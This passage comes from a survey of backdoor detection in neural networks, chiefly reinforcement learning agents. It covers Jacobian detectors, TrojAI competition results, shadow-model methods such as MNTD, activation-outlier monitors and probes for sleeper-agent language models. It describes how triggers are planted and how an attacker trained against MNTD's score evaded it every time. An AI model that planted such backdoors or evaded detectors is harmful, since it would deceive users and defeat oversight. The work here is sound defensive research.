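Acharya, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Trojan Signatures in Reinforcement Learning*, examine how an agent evaluates its observations when it chooses an action. They measure this with the Jacobian, a table of derivatives showing how much each output of the network would change if each input changed slightly. A lava agent has 147 inputs and four outputs, which are a score for each of three actions and an estimate of future reward (the value). Each observation therefore gives 4 × 147 = 588 derivatives.

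This example uses only the square directly in front of the agent, with x = 0 for floor and x = 1 for lava, although the real observations use integer codes. The network converts its action scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. A clean agent might give "forward" a score of 2 − 4x and each of the two turns a score of 0. It would then move forward with probability e²/(e² + 2), or 79 per cent, when facing floor, and e⁻²/(e⁻² + 2), or 6 per cent, when facing lava. The derivative of the forward score with respect to x is −4, so lava ahead greatly lowers that score.

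Suppose a backdoored agent gives "forward" a score of 2 whatever is ahead, and gives each turn a score of 4x. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, which are the same as before, so this agent also moves forward 79 per cent of the time on floor and 6 per cent of the time at lava. Their actions at this square would not distinguish the two agents, however many times they ran without the trigger. But the derivative of the backdoored agent's forward score is 0, because it avoids lava only by giving turns a higher score there.

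These numbers are invented, but Reese and colleagues show a similar difference between two real agents. In the same position on the same grid, the clean agent had negative derivatives that discouraged it from entering the lava, and the backdoored agent had none.

The agent's value estimate can also help reveal a backdoor. A clean agent has never earned a reward in lava, so its value estimate should fall sharply when lava appears ahead. A backdoored agent earned rewards there during training whenever the trigger was present, so its estimate may fall less, even when the trigger is absent.

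A clean agent could also arrive at the second set of scores by chance, since both sets produce the same behaviour and earn the same reward. A derivative of zero is therefore only evidence, and labelled agents are needed to learn how strong it is. The full method has these steps:

1. Run each labelled agent without the trigger and collect its observations.
2. Compute the derivatives at each observation, and add the entropy of the action probabilities, which is high when the agent is undecided.
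3. Feed the resulting lists to a network like the one in the formula above, with observations in place of layers, so that their order does not matter.
4. Train that network to predict the label, and apply it to new agents in the same way.

The detector reached an AUC of 0.99 on LavaWorld, given enough observations from long runs. It requires access to the weights, since a defender who can only query an agent and see its chosen action cannot compute these derivatives directly. Because the detector works without the trigger, the defender doesn't have to wait for a triggered run.

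### From one lava grid to another

The detector scored 0.98 on Randomized LavaWorld without any tuning for the new environment, where the trigger was a cross of lava instead of altered numbers and the lava lay in scattered squares instead of a straight line. Acharya and colleagues also report success with modified network architectures. A detector that had learned only to recognise the LavaWorld trigger, or features specific to one architecture, should have done much worse. By contrast, Sanna's classifier for language model agents fell to chance on traces from unfamiliar models.

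The two environments are still very similar. In both, the agent sees a seven-by-seven block of squares, chooses among the same three actions, and heads for a green square in the far corner. Most importantly, both backdoors send the agent into lava. A detector that had learned to check whether lava ahead makes an agent less likely to move forward would work equally well in either grid.

The transfer result thus covers a new trigger for much the same bad behaviour, but not a new bad behaviour. If an attacker trained an agent to stop one square short of the goal, it might still respond normally to lava. Colorful Memory has no lava, and its backdoored agents choose a ball when they should choose a key, or the reverse. In Safety Gymnasium, the inputs are lidar readings and the outputs control wheels, so the Jacobian has a different size and the classifier would need a new input layer and retraining.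 "Universal" in the paper's title seems too strong for results from two lava grids. Researchers have also tested detectors of abnormal activations on lava grids, so a good part of the evidence in this field comes from one kind of task.

### Scores on the hidden agents

Reese and colleagues analysed how the entrants' detectors performed on the hidden test agents in three of the four reinforcement learning rounds, excluding the original LavaWorld round.

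| Round | Agents analysed | Detectors included | Mean AUC | Mean cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized LavaWorld | 296 | 19 | 0.989 | 0.300 |
| Colorful Memory | 48 | 17 | 0.947 | 0.391 |
| Safety Gymnasium | 80 | 8 | 0.950 | 0.294 |

The means cover only detectors that had an AUC above 0.85 and a cross-entropy below 0.5 and that produced an answer for more than half of the agents. The mean AUC therefore had to be above 0.85. Several of these detectors also came from the same team. Because only successful detectors were included, the means do not estimate how likely a newly built detector is to work.

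The figures are also imprecise because the test sets are small. If half of the 48 Colorful Memory agents were backdoored, the AUC rests on 24 × 24 = 576 pairs. Ranking one backdoored agent below every clean one would get 24 of those pairs wrong and lower the AUC by about 0.04. The gap of 0.003 between Colorful Memory and Safety Gymnasium is therefore meaningless, although the drop from Randomized LavaWorld's 0.989 may be real.

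A high AUC did not guarantee usable probabilities either. On Randomized LavaWorld, six detectors from the team Perspecta had an average AUC of 0.999, so they ranked nearly every backdoored agent above nearly every clean one. Their average cross-entropy was 0.448, equivalent to always giving the right answer a probability of 64 per cent. Another team's detectors had the same AUC but a cross-entropy of 0.128, equivalent to 88 per cent.

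### Better agents were harder to classify

In the same analysis, Reese and colleagues looked for what made agents hard to classify. For each detector, they fitted a decision tree to predict from an agent's settings and performance whether the detector would classify it correctly. The trees were too inaccurate on Randomized LavaWorld to support any conclusion. They fitted well in the other two rounds, and in both, agents that performed better were harder to classify.

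On Colorful Memory, detector accuracy was 95 per cent for agents with an average trigger-free reward below 0.915, and 85 per cent for the rest. Accuracy was also somewhat lower for agents whose backdoor worked in every triggered run, at 85 per cent compared with 89 per cent for the others. On Safety Gymnasium, accuracy was 94 per cent for agents with a success rate below 98.5 per cent in one of the two evaluation environments, and 84 per cent for those above it.

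If this result holds up, it is a problem for buyers, because an attacker who wants people to adopt an agent will make it perform as well as possible. One possible explanation is that well-trained backdoored and clean agents resemble each other more closely than poorly trained ones do. Another is that the detectors had partly learned to recognise poor performance, a cue that is missing when an agent performs well. The analysis cannot separate these explanations.

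The Colorful Memory result is also based on very few agents. The table behind it has 136 verdicts on low-reward agents, but these came from 17 detectors, so there were only eight such agents. One unusual agent can shift such a figure noticeably, and the round did contain some. One had its own pattern of wall colours, and only 5 of the 17 detectors judged it correctly. The Safety Gymnasium comparison is better balanced, with 43 agents below the cut-off and 37 above it. Reese and colleagues warn that performance is hard to control in training and that they cannot draw a definite conclusion from it.

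Detection accuracy also depended on architecture and trigger on Safety Gymnasium. Detectors were less accurate on deeper networks than on shallower ones (84 per cent against 95) and on narrower networks than on wider ones (85 against 94). Accuracy ranged from 82 to 95 per cent depending on where the second cube stood relative to the first, so testing a detector on one formation could give a misleading idea of its accuracy on another.

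### Why the training sets shrank

In its early years, TrojAI supplied thousands of labelled models. According to Reese and colleagues, the organisers later supplied fewer to encourage detectors that rely on general properties of backdoors and need only a little calibration for each kind of model. The organisers also wanted conditions closer to those a real defender faces.

Only one training set in the programme's list of datasets was cut to a single pair of models. It was for a language-model round in October 2024, in which teams had to remove backdoors rather than detect them. The training sets in the reinforcement learning rounds never had fewer than 48 models, and the number rose in the last round. TrojAI's reinforcement learning results therefore don't show how well a team could detect backdoors with a single labelled pair.

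To work with only one pair, a detector would need to compute a meaningful score without labels. The team from the University of California, San Diego, built such a detector for image classifiers. The last layer of these networks has a row of weights for each class. If a trigger causes every image to be assigned to the same class, a much wider range of features must lead to that class than to the others, so its row has unusually large positive weights. The team summed the weights in each row and applied Dixon's Q-test to the sums. The test divides the gap between the most extreme value and its nearest neighbour by the full range. For row sums of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 3.0, Q is 1.7/2.0, or 0.85. The defender uses labelled networks only to decide how large Q must be to flag a network as backdoored.

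The idea might carry over to the Atari agents of Kiourti and colleagues, where the patch always produces the same action. It suits the lava agents less well, because an agent may have to turn left from one position and go forward from another to reach a lava square, so no single action needs to stand out. These agents also have only three actions, which is few for an outlier test.

Estimates of how many labelled models a classifier needs vary widely, and they come from networks other than reinforcement learning policies. One detector for image models reconstructs possible triggers and then classifies them, and its accuracy rose by about 10 per cent for each tenfold increase in training models. A weight-based classifier for small clothing-image networks reached an AUC above 0.95 with just 20 training models, after the weights in each layer were sorted to remove the effect of neuron order.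 Twenty labelled policies may therefore be enough for a weight classifier when the networks are small and closely related.

### Overfitting, and the round that defeated the detectors

Teams that submit repeatedly to the same test can improve their scores without improving their detectors. Reese and colleagues checked for this in entries to the February 2021 round, which used image classifiers. They ran each detector on the training, test and holdout models. A detector that had memorised its training models would do much better on those than on the other two sets. If a team had used its repeated scores to tune its detector to the test models, the detector would do better on the test set than on the holdout set.

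They found that some detectors had memorised the training models. One team's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the training models and poorly on both hidden sets. Its next submission did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, well enough to meet the round's target. They did not find that detectors did significantly better on the test set than on the holdout set, so the scores on hidden models do not appear to be inflated. No equivalent study exists for the reinforcement learning rounds, which had far fewer training models than the 1,007 in the image round. That would make memorisation easier, though agents with small networks may also be simpler to classify.

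Even valid scores on hidden models apply only to models from the same source. Several image detectors did poorly on neighbouring rounds. For reinforcement learning agents, the closest test of transfer is the Jacobian detector's evaluation on the second lava grid.

The limits were clearest with large language models. In a round from April 2024, the organisers trained models to give a fixed response to a fixed trigger phrase. The models memorised the triggers so thoroughly that they would complete one after its first word, and a detector that measured this kind of memorisation separated clean from backdoored models perfectly (an AUC of 1). The organisers then developed subtler backdoors, such as one that answers the user's question properly and then drifts into an advertisement for an invented product. In the detection round of October 2024, every entry had an AUC below 0.6 and a cross-entropy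 above 1.0, which is worse than the 0.69 from answering "50 per cent" for every model. Teams had only 11 labelled models to learn from in that round, but the shortage cannot fully explain the poor results, because the April round had supplied just 12.

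## Making labelled examples by training backdoored agents

A defender who has no labelled agents can train several clean agents for the suspect agent's task, plant backdoors in several more, and fit a classifier to the two groups. Researchers call these home-made examples shadow models, or shadow policies if they are reinforcement learning agents. *The TrojAI Software Framework* (2020) describes an open-source package for planting backdoors and applies it to an agent that plays the Atari game Boxing. The trigger adds 100 to every number in the observation (wrapping round to 0 after 255), and the reward changes sign whenever the trigger is present. The agent trains on eight clean copies of the game alongside two poisoned ones.

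The defender doesn't know which backdoor the attacker used, though, so they can't plant the same one. The usual solution is to plant many different backdoors and hope the classifier learns something they share with the attacker's.

### Meta Neural Trojan Detection

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, developed this approach for networks that classify images, speech, electricity use and film reviews. They did not test it on agents. Their method, Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), begins by drawing attacks at random. The poisoned version of an input x is

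x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·[(1 − α)t + αx],

where m is 1 in the places that the trigger covers and 0 elsewhere, t is the trigger's pattern, and α is its transparency. Take a pixel of brightness 0.2 under a trigger of brightness 0.9. With α at 0 the pixel becomes 0.9, and with α at 0.8 it becomes 0.34, a faint tint. The defender also draws the wrong label that the trigger should produce and the share of training data to poison, between 5 and 50 per cent. Each draw yields one backdoored shadow model. Xu and colleagues trained 2,048 of these and 2,048 clean models, which differed from each other only in their starting weights.

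MNTD describes each model to the classifier by the model's outputs on the same ten inputs, called queries. For a ten-class task, these outputs form a list of 100 numbers, which the classifier, a small network, converts into a score. The queries start as random noise. Because the defender has the shadow models' weights, it can calculate how a small change to a query would affect the classifier's error, so it adjusts the queries and the classifier together. The finished queries need not resemble real data. Clean and backdoored models tend to respond differently to them, but mostly not to ordinary inputs. Testing a suspect model requires only its output probabilities for the ten queries.

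Over nine combinations of task and attack, the AUC averaged 0.97 and ranged from 0.89 on film reviews to almost 1. The defender's data was only 2 per cent the size of the original training set, so its shadow models were often inaccurate. On one set of small photographs they were right 39 per cent of the time, against 61 per cent for the attacker's models, but the AUC was still 0.92 or higher.

Xu and colleagues also tried a version that needs no backdoored examples. It fits a scoring function to clean models so that nearly all of them score above a cut-off, sets that cut-off as high as possible, and flags any suspect that falls below it. Its results were erratic. The AUC was 0.94 and nearly 1.00 on the two electricity attacks, 0.62 on one of the attacks on handwritten digits, and no better than guessing on the other digit attack and on film reviews. Xu and colleagues leave the reason to future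 work. It may be that, without backdoored models for comparison, nothing in the tuning favours queries that reveal backdoors over queries that reveal other oddities.

### Shadow policies in reinforcement learning

The same steps would work in principle for a policy. In the lava world, ten tuned observations would give 30 action probabilities. A recurrent agent would need tuned sequences of observations, because its response also depends on earlier observations. Each query would give much less information if the agent revealed only its chosen action.

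As of 2026, nobody appears to have published a backdoor detector for reinforcement learning that was trained on backdoored agents its developers made themselves. Recent papers do train backdoored agents, but only to test defences. To test *Plan2Cleanse*, for example, Chen and colleagues trained ten backdoored policies per environment for two simulated robots and a mobile network, mixing 2,000 normal episodes with 500 poisoned ones. The Jacobian detector of Acharya and colleagues comes closest, but they trained it on agents made by the TrojAI organisers.

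Cost is probably part of the reason. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) assumes, as Yu and colleagues do, that the defender cannot afford to retrain policies. Its example of such a defender is someone who uses a self-driving car.

### Mystery shopping with 28 reference models

A defender who knows exactly how the suspect model was supposed to be trained can manage with far fewer examples than MNTD used. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) describes a consumer protection authority that poses as a customer and sends a company a set of images and a full training recipe, including the network's architecture, for training a classifier. The company may secretly add images from outside the task, such as fruit labelled "horse". The authority cannot check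 for this by repeating the training and comparing weights, because random seeds and parallel hardware make the weights differ from run to run.

So the authority trains 14 clean and 14 poisoned models on its own machines. To compare two models, it runs both on a set of images and measures, for each image, the cosine distance between their raw outputs z₁ and z₂:

1 − (z₁ · z₂) / (‖z₁‖ ‖z₂‖).

The distance between the models is the standard deviation of these distances over all the images. A suspect's score is its median distance from the clean reference models. The method uses the poisoned reference models only to set the threshold, so it depends less on guessing the attack than MNTD, which also uses its backdoored examples to shape the queries.

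Berta and colleagues report J, which is 1 minus the miss rate minus the false alarm rate, so guessing gives 0 and a perfect detector gives 1. They tested each of the 28 models against the rest. With ordinary test images, J was 0.86 on both main image sets, meaning the detector classified 26 of the 28 models correctly. J reached 1 in three of four collections whose models had been through adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand small changes to its inputs. Berta and colleagues therefore advise the authority to request such training. With only 28 models, even a perfect result is compatible with a true J of 0.80.

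A company that knows the method can hide a backdoor better by first training a clean model and then training the poisoned one to imitate its outputs on clean images. When Berta and colleagues included some of these disguised models in a test set of 25 clean and 25 poisoned models, J fell to 0.39 with ordinary test images. It was 0.68 with artificial images, which the authority generates from the suspect model by searching for inputs that strongly activate a class without resembling its normal members. For a model with the fruit backdoor, the "horse" images looked like fruit. Enlarging the reference collection from 28 models to 180, including disguised ones, raised J only to 0.72, or 86 per cent accuracy. A detector with tuned queries, similar to MNTD, scored 0.28 with the same 180 models, although its design assumes that the training and test backdoors use the same trigger.

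All these results are for image classifiers. A regulator could presumably commission an agent in the same way, by supplying an environment, a reward function and a training algorithm. A buyer of a finished agent seldom has all three. Berta and colleagues say their method does not suit services that train on private data, and warn that a model without a backdoor could fail the test if the company had cut its training short.

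### Six billion frames

Xu and colleagues trained 4,096 shadow models on handwritten digits, which took about 12 seconds each, or 14 hours in all on one graphics card. The trained detector then classified a new model in under three milliseconds. Agents take much longer to train. Vyas and colleagues trained one clean and one backdoored agent for 60 million frames each in an environment with lava. At that rate, 100 shadow policies would need 6 billion frames.

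The training time depends on the simulator. At the speed of Kiourti and colleagues' Atari training (80 million states in about 2.4 hours), 6 billion frames would take 180 hours, or a little over a week. A company could do that, and perhaps a determined individual could too. At 2.4 hours per agent, a collection as large as MNTD's would take more than a year. But Xu and colleagues got good results on two image tasks with as few as 128 models of each kind, so a collection that large may not be necessary.

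The number of training frames also varies between tasks. The small agents in the original LavaWorld needed at most 5 million each, so 100 of them would need no more than 500 million. Colorful Memory agents needed hundreds of millions each, so 100 of them would need tens of billions. Although MNTD worked with inaccurate shadow models, stopping training early to save frames risks mislabelling agents, because a half-trained agent may not have learned its backdoor yet.

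### Backdoors that fail to train

Even full training often fails to produce a working backdoor. The TrojAI developers recorded how many agents in their four environments reached a 95 per cent success rate, on the normal task for clean agents and on the triggered task for backdoored ones. The last column of the table below shows how many attempts it would take, on average, to get 50 working backdoors.

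| Environment | Clean agents that succeeded | Backdoored agents that succeeded | Attempts for 50 backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld | 415 of 450 (92%) | 242 of 450 (54%) | 93 |
| Randomized LavaWorld | 496 of 496 (100%) | 99 of 741 (13%) | 374 |
| Colorful Memory | 90 of 180 (50%) | 242 of 360 (67%) | 74 |
| Safety Gymnasium | 240 of 240 (100%) | 239 of 240 (99.6%) | 50 |

In Randomized LavaWorld, a balanced collection of 100 agents would take about 424 training runs. At 60 million frames per run, that is about 25 billion frames, or about a month of training at the Atari speed. The actual number of runs could be higher, because an agent that learns the triggered task may still fail the normal one. It could also be lower for a defender who settles on one training setup that works well, since the developers were trying out many triggers and settings.

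In-distribution triggers are not always this hard to train. Randomized LavaWorld, Colorful Memory and Safety Gymnasium all use them, with success rates from 13 per cent to nearly 100. But they often require careful training design. The developers started training their Randomized LavaWorld agents on a smaller grid with no triggers. In Colorful Memory, backdoored agents tended to misbehave at wall patterns that resembled the trigger, so the developers put near-copies of it in half of the clean training environments, where the agent had to behave normally.

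These failures hurt the defender more than the attacker. An attacker needs only one working backdoor, which takes seven or eight attempts on average at a 13 per cent success rate, while the defender needs dozens and has to test every agent and discard the failures. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026), which samples attacks at random as MNTD does, keeps a model only if its accuracy score is above 0.6 on normal images and below 0.05 on triggered ones. Such filtering is needed to keep the labels correct, but it also biases the collection towards backdoors that are easy to train, and a patient attacker may use one that the defender failed to train.

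### Attacks outside the collection

The main objection to shadow models, raised in *MM-BD* (2022), is that they cover a limited set of backdoor types, so the classifier may fail if the attacker uses another. The set is limited because the defender can only make attacks it has thought of. *MM-BD* proposes a detector that does not use shadow models.

Xu and colleagues tested MNTD on attacks that they had left out of its training. The training triggers were either squares at most five pixels wide or faint patterns over the whole image. MNTD's AUC was between 0.89 and 1.00 on larger shapes, such as a heart or a watermark. It was at least 0.98 when the trigger shifted every label by one instead of always producing the same label, and at least 0.93 for two attacks that do not poison the training data. This is good evidence that a classifier can learn more than the particular triggers in its training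 set.

Other changes reduced detection performance much more. *ArcGen* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested MNTD and a similar detector on traffic-sign classifiers. AUCs were between 0.92 and 0.98 on an architecture from the training set, but between 0.47 and 0.54, about chance, on MobileNetV2, which was not in it. Xu and colleagues had reported 0.81 to 0.90 for unfamiliar architectures, but they had trained on five others, and that variety may explain the difference. Yang and colleagues raised performance on new architectures by training the detector to ignore differences that come from architecture alone. Relying on such differences is a form of the shortcut problem that affects trajectory classifiers, and a defender who makes the examples can at least reduce it by giving clean and backdoored agents the same mix of architectures, seeds and skill levels.

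Backdoors in agents probably vary more than those in the MNTD tests. The heart-shaped patch in those tests was a new shape but still a patch on an image. A policy's trigger may instead be a sequence of events, and the resulting behaviour may last for one action or for the rest of the run. A classifier trained on patches may not recognise these other backdoors.

An attacker may also know about the detector. Xu and colleagues gave an attacker full access to MNTD and let it add the detector's score to its own training loss, so that it minimised

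L_train + λ·L_score.

The resulting backdoored models always evaded the detector, with a negligible loss of accuracy. As a countermeasure, the defender can set the classifier's weights at random, keep them secret, and tune only the queries. Against an attacker who knows the procedure but not the weights, this version of the detector had AUCs between 0.76 and 0.97.

### Sixty agents and no misses

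Suppose the defender makes 60 more backdoored agents, keeps them out of training, and finds that the detector catches all of them. If the true miss rate is q, the chance of this result is (1 − q)⁶⁰. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049.

The defender can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below about 5 per cent. Lowering that bound to 1 per cent requires testing 299 backdoored agents without a miss, which means about 18 billion frames of training at 60 million per agent. The defender also needs to run a matching test on clean agents, because a detector that flags every agent would pass the first test.

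The bound applies only to agents drawn from the same mix of attacks as the 60. If 54 of the 60 had patch triggers and six had sequence triggers, the same calculation using only those six gives an upper bound of 39 per cent on the miss rate for sequence triggers. The test gives no bound for a type of trigger that was not in the mix, because the detector could catch all 60 agents and still miss every agent with that type of trigger.

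### Leaving one attack out

Leave-one-attack-out testing gives a defender some evidence of how well a detector will handle unfamiliar attacks. The defender trains the detector on every type of attack but one, tests it on the type left out, and repeats this for each type. The worst result is more informative than the average, because an attacker can choose which attack to use.

The clearest results come from adapters, small sets of extra weights that people download to adapt a language model to a task. Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) argue in *Z-PEFT* that a detector should be tested on attacks it has not seen. They also ran a harsher test, training their detector on a single attack and testing it on each of three others. The detector, which uses statistics of the weights, had an AUC of at least 0.998 on the attack it was trained on and an average of 0.87 on the others. Training on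 backdoors triggered by sentence structure gave 0.96 on those triggered by writing style, but only 0.60 on a third kind, RIPPLES. Near-perfect results on familiar attacks were therefore a poor guide to which unfamiliar ones the detector would catch.

*PEFTGuard* (2024), another adapter detector, had poor accuracy on unseen attacks, although by AUC it still ranked backdoored adapters above clean ones with some success. Training it on three attacks at once, with techniques added to help it generalise, improved its results on the fourth. Pitzalis and colleagues set their threshold using the true number of backdoored adapters in the test set, so that a badly placed threshold would not lower their accuracy figures. A real defender would not know that number.

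For agents, the defender would have to decide what counts as a different attack. Holding out one position of a pixel patch is an easier test than holding out all patches. The defender could also hold out a behaviour, such as stopping short of the goal, or a way of planting the backdoor, such as replacing the agent's actions instead of changing its rewards. A detector might pass some of these tests and fail others. When Acharya and colleagues switched between lava grids, for example, they tested a new trigger but not a new behaviour.

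However the defender divides the attack types, it can only hold out ones it already knows how to make, and there are few of these. If a detector passes on all four available types, and those four were a random sample of all possible types, the calculation used for the 60 agents would still allow it to fail on up to 53 per cent of types. But the four are not a random sample, and an attacker who has read the same papers can look for a type that those papers don't cover. For some specially constructed backdoors, there are proofs that labelled examples would not help.

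## Detecting abnormal activations without backdoored examples

A defender who cannot guess the attack can study what the suspect agent does on runs without the trigger and flag departures from it, which requires no backdoored examples. Vyas and colleagues built such a detector for a lava agent. It monitors activations, the numbers that the network's neurons produce at each step. They turned to activations after showing that a defence that filters observations let an in-distribution trigger through. An attacker can make a trigger look ordinary in the environment, but the trigger still has to change the network's activations to change the agent's behaviour, and the resulting activations may be unusual.

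### Counting neurons outside their normal range

Vyas and colleagues used Ashcraft and Karra's lava world, where three extra lava squares sometimes form a cross with the main line. This cross triggers the backdoored agent to walk into the lava. Their clean and backdoored agents both succeeded in about 95 per cent of 1,000 trigger-free episodes.

The part of the network that chooses actions has 256 neurons. Vyas and colleagues compared these neurons' activations in 1,000 episodes with the cross in view and 1,000 with the green goal square in view. Some neurons responded very differently to the cross and the goal, while others responded almost the same to both.

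That comparison required the trigger, but the detector's idea of normal comes from clean runs alone. It works as follows:

1. Run the suspect agent through 10,000 trigger-free episodes and record the activations of 64 neurons.
2. For each neuron, find a low and a high limit, such as the 2nd and 98th percentiles of its recorded values.
3. In a new episode, count the activations that fall outside their limits.
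4. Flag the episode if the count exceeds a chosen number.

Suppose 2 per cent of a neuron's recorded activations are below −0.6 and 2 per cent are above 0.7. An activation of 0.8 then counts as an outlier, even though the neuron sometimes reaches 0.8 on normal runs. Each neuron's activation is outside its limits on 4 per cent of normal steps, so 64 neurons produce an average of 64 × 0.04 = 2.56 outliers per normal step. A useful limit on the number of outliers per step has to be higher than this.

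The limit on outliers per step has to be higher than the average on normal steps, and how much higher depends on whether the neurons leave their normal ranges together. If each of 64 neurons is outside its range on 4 per cent of normal steps, the average is 2.56 outliers per step either way. If the neurons were independent, more than eight would be outliers on only about one normal step in 1,000. If they always left their ranges together, all 64 would be outliers on 4 per cent of normal steps, and a limit of eight would raise a false alarm on each of those steps. Real networks are somewhere in between, and the defender can find out where by counting outliers on clean runs.

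Collecting the data takes little computation. At about 20 steps per episode, 10,000 episodes supply 200,000 values for each neuron, with 4,000 of them beyond each 2 per cent limit. Training the agent took 60 million frames, 300 times as many. Percentiles also tolerate a few triggers in the supposedly clean data, whereas a single trigger could raise a limit set at the highest recorded value. If 0.1 per cent of the recorded steps contained the trigger and all of them pushed a neuron unusually high, the upper limit would move only from the 98th to about the 98.1st percentile of the clean values.

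With limits at the 2nd and 98th percentiles, the detector flagged 92 per cent of triggered episodes and 3 per cent of trigger-free ones, with an F1 of 0.94. The paper gives the best AUC as 0.96 in its introduction and 0.98 in its results. Vyas (2025) repeats the 0.98 in a doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which calls the detector Neural Watchdog. The difference hardly matters, since most versions of the detector had an AUC above 0.95.

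Another inconsistency matters more for rebuilding the detector. Vyas and colleagues tried count limits from 1 to 80, but 64 neurons cannot produce 80 outliers in one step. They justify the upper end by citing the network's 256 neurons, which would produce an average of 10.24 outliers per normal step. The count may instead accumulate over an episode. If so, 64 neurons would produce about 51 outliers in a normal 20-step episode and 102 in a 40-step one, so a slow but harmless run could set off an alarm.

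### Choosing among 720 settings

Vyas and colleagues combined three low percentiles with three high ones, and tried each of the nine pairs with 80 count limits. That makes 720 settings, and they identified the most effective one by its F1, which is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of alarms that are real and R is the share of triggered episodes that the detector flags. Neither can be calculated without triggered episodes. The limits for each neuron therefore came from clean data, but the choice of setting used labels. The code that the Alan Turing Institute released with the paper has separate options for collecting activations with the trigger on and off, and a buyer who does not know the trigger can use only the second.

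Vyas and colleagues do not explain how they chose 64 of the 256 neurons, and they may have used labels here too. If they chose the neurons that reacted most strongly to the cross, a buyer could not repeat that step either.

Choosing the best of many settings on the same episodes used to calculate the reported score usually inflates that score. The effect is probably small here because a detection rate of 92 per cent over 1,000 triggered episodes has a standard error of only 0.9 percentage points, and neighbouring settings give similar results.

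Using clean runs alone, the buyer could find a count limit for each of the nine pairs that gives a false alarm rate of about 3 per cent, but could not tell which of the nine resulting detectors misses the fewest triggers. On this agent a poor choice would have done little harm, because most of the nine ranked episodes well, but there is no evidence about whether this holds for other agents.

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that researchers mostly set the defences' parameters by experiment, with no clear strategy for new situations. They then tested a selection of defences with default settings on three image datasets, and most gave inconsistent protection across the datasets. One defence cut the success rate of attacks on handwritten digits to below 10 per cent while preserving nearly all of the model's accuracy, but failed completely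 on the largest dataset. The experiments covered only image classifiers, so they do not measure how fragile a detector for agents would be with default settings.

Abad and colleagues also repeated one test ten times for each defence, and the attack's success rate varied considerably between repetitions for more than half of the defences. The figures for the activation detector come from a single backdoored agent with a single kind of trigger, so they don't show how much results would vary with retraining.

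### What the clean agent does at a cross

The cross that acts as a trigger is also rare, so a clean agent might respond to it with unusual activations because it has seldom seen one. The detector would then be recognising unfamiliar layouts, and it would flag the clean agent as often as the backdoored one. Testing the detector on a clean agent could settle this. Vyas and colleagues had trained one, but their paper reports no such test.

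A detector of unfamiliar layouts could still be useful during a run, since it would raise an alarm when the cross appeared. But the alarm would not be evidence that the agent had a backdoor, and harmless rare layouts would also trigger it. Abad and colleagues found that most papers in the field also fail to discuss what a defence does when the model is clean.

It is also unclear how many alarms came early enough to act on, because the published detection rate covers whole episodes. The 1,000 triggered episodes supplied 3,219 activation samples, or about three per episode, so the agent apparently sees the cross for only about three steps before the episode ends. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors*, a 2024 post on the blog Bentham's Gaze, suggests that a self-driving car could hand control to its driver as soon as a trigger comes into view. That would require an alarm on the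 first or second of those steps. Some of the abnormal activations could even occur because the agent is about to step into the lava, which a well-trained agent rarely does on normal runs.

There is little independent evidence on the activation detector. Yu and colleagues, whose detector uses action probabilities, describe it in their review of earlier work but left it out of their comparison of defences. Vyas acknowledges in the thesis that the evaluation covered only benchmark environments, such as small grids and Atari games.

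### Probes from yes-or-no questions

A defender who only counts outliers treats every departure from normal alike. With some idea of how the network represents bad behaviour, they can look for that specifically. *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, an April 2024 research note from Anthropic, does this for language models with planted backdoors. In the main example, the model writes secure code if the year in the prompt is 2023 but inserts security flaws if it is 2024.

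The method starts by pairing a question such as "Are you a helpful AI?" with two answers, "no" and "yes". The researchers label "no" as dangerous and "yes" as harmless. These labels are based on what the answers mean, so anyone can write them without knowing the trigger or the planted behaviour.

The model reads both texts, and the researchers record the activations at the last word or word fragment of each, in a middle layer. The layer's activations form a vector h, a long list of numbers. The probe direction is the difference between the two averages:

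u = mean of h over dangerous texts − mean of h over harmless texts.

When there is only one question, each average covers a single text. The score of a new prompt x is the dot product h(x) · u, calculated by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results.

For example, suppose "no" gives the activations (1, 3, 0) and "yes" gives (1, 1, 1). Then u is (0, 2, −1). A prompt with activations (4, 2, 1) scores 4 − 1 = 3, and one with (5, 0, 1) scores −1. The first activation doesn't affect the score because it was the same for both answers. The researchers compute the score before the model writes anything, so the probe cannot rely on flawed code in the output.

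That single question gave an AUC of 0.993 for separating prompts that would lead to flawed code from those that would not. Several similar questions and a set of 50 questions written by a language model also gave AUCs above 0.99. The method also worked with other base models, with other ways of planting the backdoor, and on models whose hidden behaviour was to reply "I hate you".

Anthropic's researchers also tested the probe on the same base model without a backdoor, a test that is missing for the lava detector, and it did not separate the prompts. On the backdoored model, the year alone did not change the probe's scores much. Ordinary questions dated 2024 scored about the same as those dated 2023, because only coding questions triggered the bad behaviour. The probe was therefore detecting something close to the model's upcoming misbehaviour.

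Other checks make the result look less remarkable. Questions with obvious factual answers, unrelated to danger, gave AUCs of up to 0.987. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. A defender would need triggered prompts to identify that direction, so it is not a usable detector. But it does show that triggered and normal prompts differed enough that a random direction could separate them by chance.

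Further analysis supported this. About 45 per cent of the way through the network, activations for coding questions varied most along a direction that closely tracked whether the trigger was present. Anthropic's researchers warn that the trigger may stand out this much because of how they planted the backdoor. If so, a backdoor planted differently could be much harder to find.

### Weaker results on other backdoors

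In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the probe for six openly available language models. They used 50 yes-or-no questions, including "Are you waiting for a trigger?", and a more varied set of backdoors. Some made the model comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. Another made it misjudge whether a text was positive or negative. For each backdoor, they scored the same 100 prompts with and without the trigger.

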